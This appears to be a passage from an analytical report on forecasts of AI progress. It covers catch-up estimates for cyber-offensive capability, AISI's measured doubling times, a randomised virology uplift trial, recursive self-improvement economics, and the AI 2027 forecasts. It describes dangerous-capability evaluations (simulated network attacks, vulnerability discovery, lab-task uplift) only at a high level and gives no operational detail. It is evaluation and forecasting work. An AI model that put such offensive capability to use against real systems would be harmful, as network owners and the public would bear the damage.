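Logan Graham of Anthropic gave an estimate at the launch, which Axios reported. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes another from Alex Stamos, an executive at the security company Corridor. Stamos was concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May, Dario Amodei estimated how far Chinese models were behind Anthropic's, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. Anthropic's *Expanding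 Project Glasswing* gave an estimate for the industry in June. The table converts these estimates into dates.

| Forecaster | Made in | Who would catch up | Time needed | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logan Graham | April 2026 | Other AI companies | 6 to 18 months | October 2026 to October 2027 |
| Alex Stamos | April 2026 | Open-weight models | About 6 months | About October 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | May 2026 | Chinese models | 6 to 12 months | November 2026 to May 2027 |
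| Anthropic | June 2026 | Many other AI companies | 6 to 12 months | December 2026 to June 2027 |

OpenAI came close to matching Claude Mythos Preview within weeks. CFR's *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* had repeated a report that the company was about six months behind, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month that Mythos Preview appeared. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test AI.

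GPT-5.5 had not fully caught up, however. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed that simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and also completed a second one that no model had completed before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen security benchmarks into an index, on which Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. In April, OpenAI was therefore four or five months behind at the trend's pace. At that pace it would have caught up in August or September, shortly before Graham's earliest date, and it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September.

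Graham seems to have slightly overestimated how long OpenAI would need, so this estimate doesn't appear to fit the common criticism that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products to advertise them. Anthropic's June forecast is harder to judge because it doesn't define "many" companies or a "Mythos-class" model, and its earliest date has only just arrived.

Open-weight models pose a separate problem because nobody can monitor or withdraw them once they have been downloaded. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best of them are four to seven months behind the leading closed models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It got about as far in simulated attacks as Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. Open-weight models released between January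 and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

Amodei's 6 to 12 months was therefore reasonable for ordinary progress, and perhaps a little too long. But Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend, and AISI warns that the gap it measured doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead in April, the trend for closed models reached its level in roughly November. Open-weight models four to seven months behind that trend would reach the same level between about March and June 2027. Most of that period falls within Amodei's range, but all of it is well after Stamos's date.

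Results from the summer are consistent with this. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 set a record for open-weight models but was far behind the leading US models on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights at the end of July. With a lag of four to seven months, a July model would match closed models from December to March, before Mythos Preview appeared. The wide performance gap therefore doesn't show that the lag had grown.

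### The AI Security Institute's doubling times

AISI also measures how quickly AI is improving at security tasks, and its estimates soon went out of date. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, a figure it published in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By February 2026 its internal estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend implied, as AISI reported in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

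Like METR, AISI calculates time horizons, here for an 80% success rate. It timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. To keep the results comparable, it limited every model to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per task. Without that limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

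AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, which had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. An 8-hour horizon is 30 times as long, or about 4.9 doublings:

4.9 × 8 months ≈ 39 months

4.9 × 4.7 months ≈ 23 months

The first rate gives a date of December 2028 and the second August 2027. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time, so these dates are somewhat late. Starting from a horizon four times as long would move them to August 2027 and November 2026, both still later than Mythos Preview's results.

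This doesn't establish an 8-hour horizon for Mythos Preview, because six tasks are a small sample and AISI has few human completion times for them. AISI also doesn't know whether the two models' results reflect an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI tested its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which suggested that the estimate did not depend heavily on any one model. However, this check measured only how well the line fit past models, and the next two models were well above it. AISI describes its fitted curve as "not a future prediction", but governments use such trends to prepare. Anyone who relied on the published figure in the spring of 2026 was using a doubling time that AISI had already cut by about 40% internally.

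### Simulated attacks and security research

None of these results shows that AI can do the work of a top security research team. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw from developing a way to exploit it, and its benchmarks mostly measure exploit development. AISI's simulated attacks come closer to a complete job. The one GPT-5.5 completed has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. But the model starts with access to a network that AISI built with weaknesses to find. Nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm.

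A research team also has to decide which systems are worth months of attention, and it may have to invent new methods. OpenAI's definition of Critical includes one such ability, devising novel attacks from a general goal. However, a model can reach Critical without it, and when OpenAI designated Astra, it described the other ability in the definition, finding and exploiting unknown flaws.

People also still have to fix the flaws AI finds. In May, Amodei said Mythos had found tens of thousands of flaws that Anthropic had not made public, because only a small fraction had been fixed. AI had therefore sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them.

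### Biology

OpenAI gave similar advance notice for biology in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level in that field. AISI found that models first matched PhD-level experts on open-ended written questions in chemistry and biology in 2024, and later exceeded them by up to 60%.

The largest randomised trial of whether access to AI models helps beginners in a laboratory found no significant difference on its main outcome. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone on tasks that represent a virology workflow, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without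 the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) had predicted success rates of 27% and 12%. A 27% rate would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group.

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would succeed, but the trial is less clear about how much AI helps. Their figures implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25 (27 divided by 12). Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated a factor of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35. The forecast factor is near the top of that range, so the trial doesn't rule it out. So few people succeeded that even if AI had tripled the odds of success, a trial of this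 size would have detected the effect only 73% of the time.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, the share of people who reached the step was also higher in the AI group.

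AISI found a much larger effect on planning, an earlier stage of the work. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a virology procedure as those using the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The two findings are compatible, because a beginner can have a good plan and still fail to carry it out.

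The trial cannot show what newer models can do. Most of the models tested date from before July 2025, and GPT-5 became available only in August. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology models have since reduced errors in planning and analysis. People are also getting better at using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

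The trial also provides little evidence about experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask better follow-up questions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has separate thresholds for the two groups. The lower one concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who are broadly similar to the trial's participants. The higher one concerns well-funded teams that could use AI in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists in the world. This higher threshold is much closer to automated research, and a trial of beginners can't show whether a model has reached it.

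### Energy, robotics and weapons development

Anthropic named energy, robotics and weapons development in its early-2027 projection but didn't give a separate date for any of them. Other forecasts cover these fields indirectly. Anthropic's 2025 expectation of powerful AI by early 2027 implies major advances in energy and robotics research around then. OpenAI expects AI to make more significant discoveries from 2028 but doesn't specify a field. Google DeepMind's 2030 date is for non-physical tasks, so it covers design work but not building or testing a machine.

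People can check a forecast only if it gives a specific result as well as a date. A robotics forecast, for example, might list factory tasks that an AI-designed robot would have to complete without help.

### AI research as an early proxy

Because Anthropic tests only AI research, its conclusions about the other fields depend on treating AI research as an "early proxy" for them. The phrase could mean that AI will automate AI research first, so a model that can't automate AI research can't automate weapons research either. Anthropic relied on this reasoning in February 2026 when it rated the risk as very low in every field. The phrase could also mean that the other fields will follow soon afterwards, which needs separate evidence.

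METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* calls the proxy claim "likely to be correct" but asks for an explicit argument. METR suggested comparing AI with human experts in each field, running randomised trials, or asking experts who have tried to automate their own work. It did not investigate the claim deeply because it lacks expertise in fields such as cyber security and biological weapons, so its agreement is only weak support for the claim.

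Anthropic's policy gives three reasons for testing only AI research. The first is that AI research probably suits AI's current strengths, which supports the view that AI will automate it before the other fields. The second is that it is easier to assess, which has no bearing on the order. The third is that faster AI research could quickly bring on the dangers in the other fields, which could be true whichever field AI automates first.

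Cyber security is the best available test of whether ratings for AI research give early warning of capabilities in other sensitive fields, and the results suggest that they do not. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber security in February 2026 and designated one as Critical in September. According to the newsletter The Random Archivist, it did not place a model at High for AI self-improvement until it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anyone who used the self-improvement rating as a warning for cyber security would have been nine months late at the High level, and would still have had no warning at the Critical level.

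Anthropic could fairly answer that these levels measure danger and that OpenAI did not design them to be equally hard to reach in every field. A model can be dangerous to computer networks long before it can replace a research team. So AI research could still be the first field in which AI replaces whole teams, even though progress in that field gave no early warning of dangerous cyber capabilities.

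The proxy is more accurate for the pace of progress. AISI calculates from METR's results that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own February estimate of 4.7 months for security tasks. Mythos Preview was also ahead of the trend in both areas, by about five months on Anthropic's general capability index and seven on Epoch AI's cyber index. This similarity is unsurprising because both kinds of work involve a lot of code, and a computer can often check the results within minutes.

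Progress may be much slower in fields where ideas take longer to test. A model that can test an idea in one minute could run about 10,000 tests in a week, one after another. If each test is a laboratory experiment that takes a week, the model would get one result in that time. Better AI can choose a more promising experiment, but it can't make cells grow much faster.

Physical work also requires skills that are hard to learn from text. Participants in both halves of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Automated laboratories could remove some of this difficulty.

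An AI company can also train its models on records of its own code and experiments, including the failures, but it has no comparable data on power stations or factory robots unless it buys or produces it. The specialised biology models show that developers can close such a gap when they can get existing data.

Faster AI research could still speed up progress in the other fields, as Anthropic argues. If automated research produced much more capable AI, those systems could make up for some of the missing data and design better experiments, but they would still need time for physical tests. The argument is therefore strongest for cyber security, where AI is already far advanced, and weaker for energy or robotics.

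Secrecy makes weapons research especially hard to judge. Developers usually can't train or test their models on classified work, which should slow AI down there. But secrecy would also hide any progress governments made with AI. METR accepted Anthropic's February rating partly because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field. The absence of such reports is much weaker evidence in weapons research, because a government laboratory would probably keep a success secret.

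## Whether automating research work speeds up research

Most of the forecasts assume that research will go faster once AI does more of it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as an integral part of the research pipeline at leading companies, and says some observers take this as evidence that full automation is on the way. Even if full automation does arrive, its effect on the speed of progress depends on what else research needs.

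### When AI speeds up only part of the work

Suppose AI does a share s of a company's research work k times as fast as people did, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does 60% of the work ten times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 46, including 40 for the work that AI hasn't sped up. Even if AI did its 60% instantly, the project would still take 40 days.

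| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall speed if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

The steps that aren't automated limit how much automation can speed up research, an effect computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has already run into this limit, with code review as one bottleneck. Its staff also come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

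The formula assumes that the company keeps doing the same mix of work. In practice, the company can do more of the work that AI has sped up, such as testing twenty versions of an idea instead of three. If the extra tests can replace some of the thought that people used to put into choosing an idea, the formula underestimates how much research speeds up.

### Adding computing power

Research also needs chips to run experiments on. A simple way to allow for this is to hold computing power fixed and make progress proportional to

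L^a

where L is the amount of research labour and a is a number between 0 and 1. If a were 1, ten times the labour would bring ten times the progress. If it were 0, extra labour would make no difference.

Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for Redwood Research, that engineers working ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster, gives one value for a:

10^a = 1.7, so a ≈ 0.23

To double the rate of progress, engineers would then have to work about 20 times as fast (2^(1/0.23) ≈ 20).

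This is only an illustration, because Greenblatt offered a rough guess about one case. The value of a is disputed and depends on whose labour is counted. In his rough model for research staff as a whole, making everyone almost five times as fast would make progress 1.9 times as fast, which implies an a of about 0.4.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gets a third value for the exponent from spending. It uses the standard economic result that, if a company divides its budget well, the exponent for each input equals that input's share of spending. Otherwise the company could make faster progress by moving money between chips and researchers. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put the exponent for researchers at about 1/3.

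| Basis for the estimate | a | Labour speedup needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's tenfold case, engineers only | 0.23 | About 20 times |
| Salaries' share of training costs | 0.33 | 8 times |
| Greenblatt's rough model, all research staff | 0.40 | About 6 times |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because Greenblatt's figures are for AI progress as a whole, while the cost share is for the research effort behind it.

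METR's autumn investigation of Anthropic allows a rough check of Greenblatt's guess, made a year earlier, that a is 0.23. METR estimated that progress there had become 1.9 times as fast, and Noahpinion quotes its guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Together, these figures imply that AI made progress about 72% faster. With an a of 0.23, the 12-fold productivity gain that staff reported would make progress 77% faster, so Greenblatt's guess fits well.

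However, an a of 0.4 fits just as well if staff were only about four times as productive, and people often overstate such gains. The two figures also have different baselines, since staff compared themselves with having no AI at all, while METR compared recent progress with a period when AI was already giving some help. The public evidence therefore isn't enough to tell whether productivity rose a great deal with little effect on the pace of research, or rose less but had a larger effect for its size.

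### How far labour can replace computing power

With a fixed exponent, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Economists call the measure of how easily one input replaces another the elasticity of substitution. The model above has an elasticity of 1. At 0.5, it becomes the bottleneck formula, which has a ceiling that no amount of labour can exceed.

The difference becomes much larger once AI can supply labour in bulk. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* compares automated research to replacing a single family of AI researchers with a city the size of New York, or roughly two million times as many people. With *a* = 0.23, progress would be about 28 times as fast. Under the bottleneck formula, with labour as 60% of the work, it would be 2.5 times as fast, only slightly faster than with ten times the labour.

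Nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure it in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using changes in the price of labour relative to computing power. If companies shift heavily towards chips when researchers become more expensive, the two are probably easy to substitute for each other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One problem is that nobody knows whether larger models also need larger experiments. If they do, a growing share of research could depend on chips.

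Companies could produce better evidence. They could randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power, though that would be expensive, or vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option that Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either one alone helped little but doubling both helped a lot, labour would be a poor substitute for computing power.

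The answer matters because experiments use so much computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

### A 52-fold result on one task

Claude's results on one of Anthropic's regular tests look far more dramatic than any of these figures. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But in August Anthropic still found that AI had not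 doubled the speed of the company's research.

The figure of 52 measures how much faster the finished program runs than the starting one, not how much faster Claude works than a person, so it can't be used as k in the bottleneck formula. It also depends on how much waste the starting program contains, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. Engineers have usually already removed much of the waste from the programs that train a company's best models. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level program that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so AI could make it at most twice as fast.

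Large improvements to one part of training can also leave little to gain from improving it further. Suppose two processes each use half of a company's training compute and AI makes one of them 52 times as efficient. The company then needs about 51% as much compute as before (50 + 50/52), so overall efficiency almost doubles. Any further improvement to the same process saves less than 1% of the original amount. Progress speeds up for a while, then stalls unless AI also learns to improve the other process, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

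The task does show how quickly AI has improved at a common kind of research work, in which somebody has already chosen the goal and a computer can measure success. More recent evidence suggests that research as a whole is starting to speed up too. METR estimated that the acceleration at Anthropic was close to a doubling, and Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* reports that the company has acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. Woodhouse says this would largely meet Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, but that definition is about AI building its own successor. Woodhouse confuses it with the separate doubling test in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

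### Why the feedback could be strong

The bottleneck formula allows large speedups if AI takes over nearly all of the work. Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never became good at choosing what to study. It imagines researchers who spend most of their time on the "single-digit fraction" of the work that sets the direction, while Claude does the rest. If that fraction were 5%, research could in principle be up to 20 times as fast.

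Some evidence suggests that AI can take over more than the routine work. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Anthropic scored the results by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for roughly $18,000.

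The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. A problem with a numerical score also suits agents that can try many approaches at once, so the result is weaker evidence about research where nobody yet knows how to recognise a good answer.

AI could also relieve the shortage of chips by finding better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues say that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A company can therefore run many more experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. If AI finds such improvements faster, each one helps free chips for the experiments that lead to the next.

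Progress can speed up even if each improvement takes more work than the last. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that more contributors can work in parallel, and that shared methods and results save them from repeating each other's work. Copies of an AI system have both advantages. But the paper sets a stricter standard for recursive self-improvement. Each system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and these gains must continue from one system to the next. Running ten times as many agents would not by itself meet that standard, even if it sped up research.

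### What could hold it back

In most fields, ideas have become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms also suggest that better algorithms alone don't speed up the search for new ones enough to keep progress accelerating. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly find that although AI progress has accelerated, each unit of it has cost more than the last.

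Better algorithms may also need more chips to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study which found that, in the first stage of training, algorithms became about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. AI might therefore discover excellent algorithms that a company can't benefit from until it has much more computing power. Adding computing power depends on money, electricity and permission to build. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

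Training data could be another limit. In mathematics and programming, AI can generate its own data by writing problems and keeping the answers that pass a check. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that optimists expect this to let AI automate AI research and then other work, but argues that AI will probably need new methods before it can learn efficiently from few examples. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might help produce the necessary training data, since people are only beginning to learn how to build good practice environments for models.

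People may also remain a bottleneck as long as they have better research judgment than AI and have to check its work. METR did not find significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, which weakens this objection for the near future, but a limit that has little effect when research moves at twice the normal pace might matter much more at five times.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues combine these forces in a single condition for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Full automation isn't enough, because fully automated research would still slow down if ideas became harder to find more quickly than AI became better at finding them.

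They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. By their figures, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, that gain must increase research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

For the actual figure they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI made engineers no more productive at the start and four times as productive at the end, as Anthropic's staff estimated for Mythos Preview. That is about 9% per point:

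1.09^16 ≈ 4

At 15% per point, staff would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but appeared to be getting stronger. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Staff's reported productivity later doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. This fits the pattern, since the gain would exceed 15% per point if the models were less than five points apart on the index.

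The 15% requirement is very uncertain. It is based on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates, including one in which efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, the requirement falls to about 7% per point, and the observed 9% would meet it. If research effort has instead grown ninefold a year, which is possible now that companies use so much AI in their research, the requirement rises to about 31%.

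The 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think staff overestimated their gains and because research effort includes computing power as well as labour. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in staff productivity multiplies total effort by only about 1.6, which is just under 3% per point. The loop would then have to be about five times as strong to sustain itself.

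That is at the lower end of Naam's September estimate that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger. Naam still expects AI to improve extremely quickly by the standards of other technologies, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. His argument that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating has held up less well, because two months later METR reported a near doubling at Anthropic.

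A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. Say its strength is 1 when it can just sustain itself and 0.6 on the figures from Cunningham and colleagues (9% divided by 15%). One improvement then leads to another that is 0.6 times as large, which leads to a third that is 0.36 times as large, and so on. Together they add up to 2.5 times the original improvement:

1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

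At Naam's implied strength of 0.1 to 0.2, the total would be only 1.1 to 1.25 times the original. If AI has made progress at Anthropic 72% faster, as METR's figures suggest, the strength would be about 0.4. This estimate is crude because the later improvements take time to arrive. By the same estimate, doubling Anthropic's rate of progress would take a strength of 0.5, which is still well below what the loop would need to sustain itself.

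The speed at which effects build up depends on how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this factor has been neglected. If every generation of AI were twice as efficient as the last and took six months to build, efficiency would rise fourfold in a year. If each generation took one month, efficiency would rise about 4,000-fold. Growth is exponential in both cases, and would be faster than exponential only if the generations became shorter or the gains larger. The paper finds that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, but that growth can be faster than exponential without doing this.

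Any acceleration might also be limited to certain kinds of work. The loop only requires AI to get better at finding algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate in the near term on easily checked tasks like this than on economically valuable work in general. Other fields might still benefit if, for example, AI discovered a way to learn new skills from very little data.

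## How independent forecasters compare

Independent forecasters have guessed both too high and too low. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted more progress in 2025 than occurred. A larger group of forecasters came close on most benchmarks for that year, but their forecast of AI companies' revenue was only about half the actual figure. Independent forecasts of when research will be automated also depend on a few uncertain numbers, some of which come from the developers.

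### How AI 2027 arrived at its date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company automates coding in early 2027 and develops superintelligence by the end of that year. The dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing, as his co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

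The group's model forecasts when AI companies will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. It uses two methods. The simpler one extrapolates METR's 80% time horizon until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. The other estimates when AI will reach top scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, then adds the time needed to get from there to real work at an AI company.

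In the simpler method, the forecasters gave a 45% weight to growth that is faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 5 months, even an infinite number of doublings takes only 50:

5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50

The time horizon would therefore become infinite in a little over four years, even before accounting for AI speeding up its own development. An infinite horizon means that AI could do tasks of any length that people can do.

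### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

A physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model in June 2025. One objection was that AI's starting capability doesn't affect when the curve reaches an infinite horizon. It takes 50 months whether today's horizon is 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* says that anyone who assumes a much shorter time horizon today should also assume a slower first doubling, which would delay the whole curve. This answers the objection about horizons of nanoseconds, but the forecast date still depends on the length of the first doubling and on how much shorter each later doubling is. The AI 2027 forecasters chose the second number largely by intuition, and later changed it from 10% to 8%. If the first doubling takes 5 months, that change alone moves the point at which the horizon becomes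 infinite from 50 months to 62.5.

Their main argument for this kind of curve is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no limit to its horizon, so if AI can reach that point, the doublings must eventually get shorter. They also argue that very long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that learns them can handle much longer tasks. Neither argument establishes when the doublings start to shorten. Lifland guesses that the change becomes substantial for tasks that take weeks to months, and he concedes that the model's curve is too aggressive for shorter tasks.

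titotal also found that the model gave absurd results for the past, and the authors traced this to a bug. They had assumed that AI was making research 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Halfway between those points, the code used the geometric mean of the two speeds:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to average only the gains above normal speed:

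1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The code therefore had AI speeding up research much too soon. It also implied, when run backwards, that AI had once made research slower than it would have been without AI.

Fixing this bug delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. Together with other corrections, many suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, the fix moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors paid each critic $500.

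titotal thinks people shouldn't base major decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it, and showed that very different curves fit METR's data about equally well. The authors agree about the curves. They reply that people have to make such decisions anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Both positions are reasonable, but a model whose median moves by more than two years after a round of corrections can't distinguish a 2027 date from a 2029 one. Lifland had partly allowed for this. His own median was 2030, later than the model's, because he expected it to contain unknown mistakes.

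METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that by October 2026, AI had sped up progress there by about 72%. On the corrected curve, which is a rough guide, that speedup corresponds to a little under half of the progress needed to get from the AI of early 2025 to a superhuman coder.

### How the scenario's predictions have held up

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, a self-assessment from February 2026, estimates that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. It compares the actual and predicted rates of change for each quantity forecast. For example, a score that took nine months to rise by the amount predicted for six was moving at 67% of the predicted pace.

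That figure depends on how the authors average the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within categories first and then across them. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They use the lower figure because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it, which is a sensible reason.

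The scenario's forecast of how much AI speeds up programmers got one of the worst grades, but this grade may be too harsh. The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario before METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down, and it now thinks it overestimated the initial speedup. In comments on the grading, it said the actual speedup in late 2025 was about what it had thought the speedup was in early 2025.

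Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions for 2025 were right. AI agents became useful for coding and research but remained unreliable, and few people used them as personal assistants. The race between companies was closer than expected. The leading company in the scenario is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors estimated that the real lead was no more than two months.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used about 75%. Some of the rise from 65% may come from changes in method, because the project dropped old predictions and split one measure in two. It considered "Coding Automation", the scenario's account of early 2026, very accurate. The account of mid-2026 was less accurate. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, as it does in the scenario, and American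 companies had not secured their systems against their own AI agents.

The largest numerical error in the scenario was its forecast of public concern about AI, which was much too high. Revenue was higher than the scenario forecast, according to a comment quoted by Second Thoughts.

The forecasters grade their own predictions, as OpenAI did with its research intern forecast. But they wrote down specific numbers in advance and published a spreadsheet of the results, so critics can check the calculation or average the results differently.

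### How the authors' dates have moved

Kokotajlo soon moved his median from 2027 to 2028, as Mowshowitz notes in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He and Lifland moved their forecasts later still during 2025, as did other people. According to Wiblin (2026), OpenAI's first reasoning models made short timelines popular early in 2025, but opinion swung back in the second half of the year.

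Newspapers exaggerated how much the AI Futures Project's forecasts had changed. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the Guardian, the Washington Post and others compared the old most likely date with new median dates. The two can differ by years in a single forecast. If 2027 is the most likely year but the predicted AI might also take decades to arrive, the median can be well after 2027.

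AI Futures Project now forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) again moved the dates earlier, with Kokotajlo's median going from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Both had concluded that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months:

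log₂ 3 × 4 ≈ 6.3

The forecasters gave little weight to predictions by researchers at AI companies that automated research was coming even sooner, noting that many other researchers disagree. But they would count it as good evidence against an automated coder by 2029 if nobody at these companies expected one by then.

### Three methods and one date

The August update added two methods that don't use time horizons. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the authors prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Its simplest form assumes that the gain above normal speed doubles at regular intervals.

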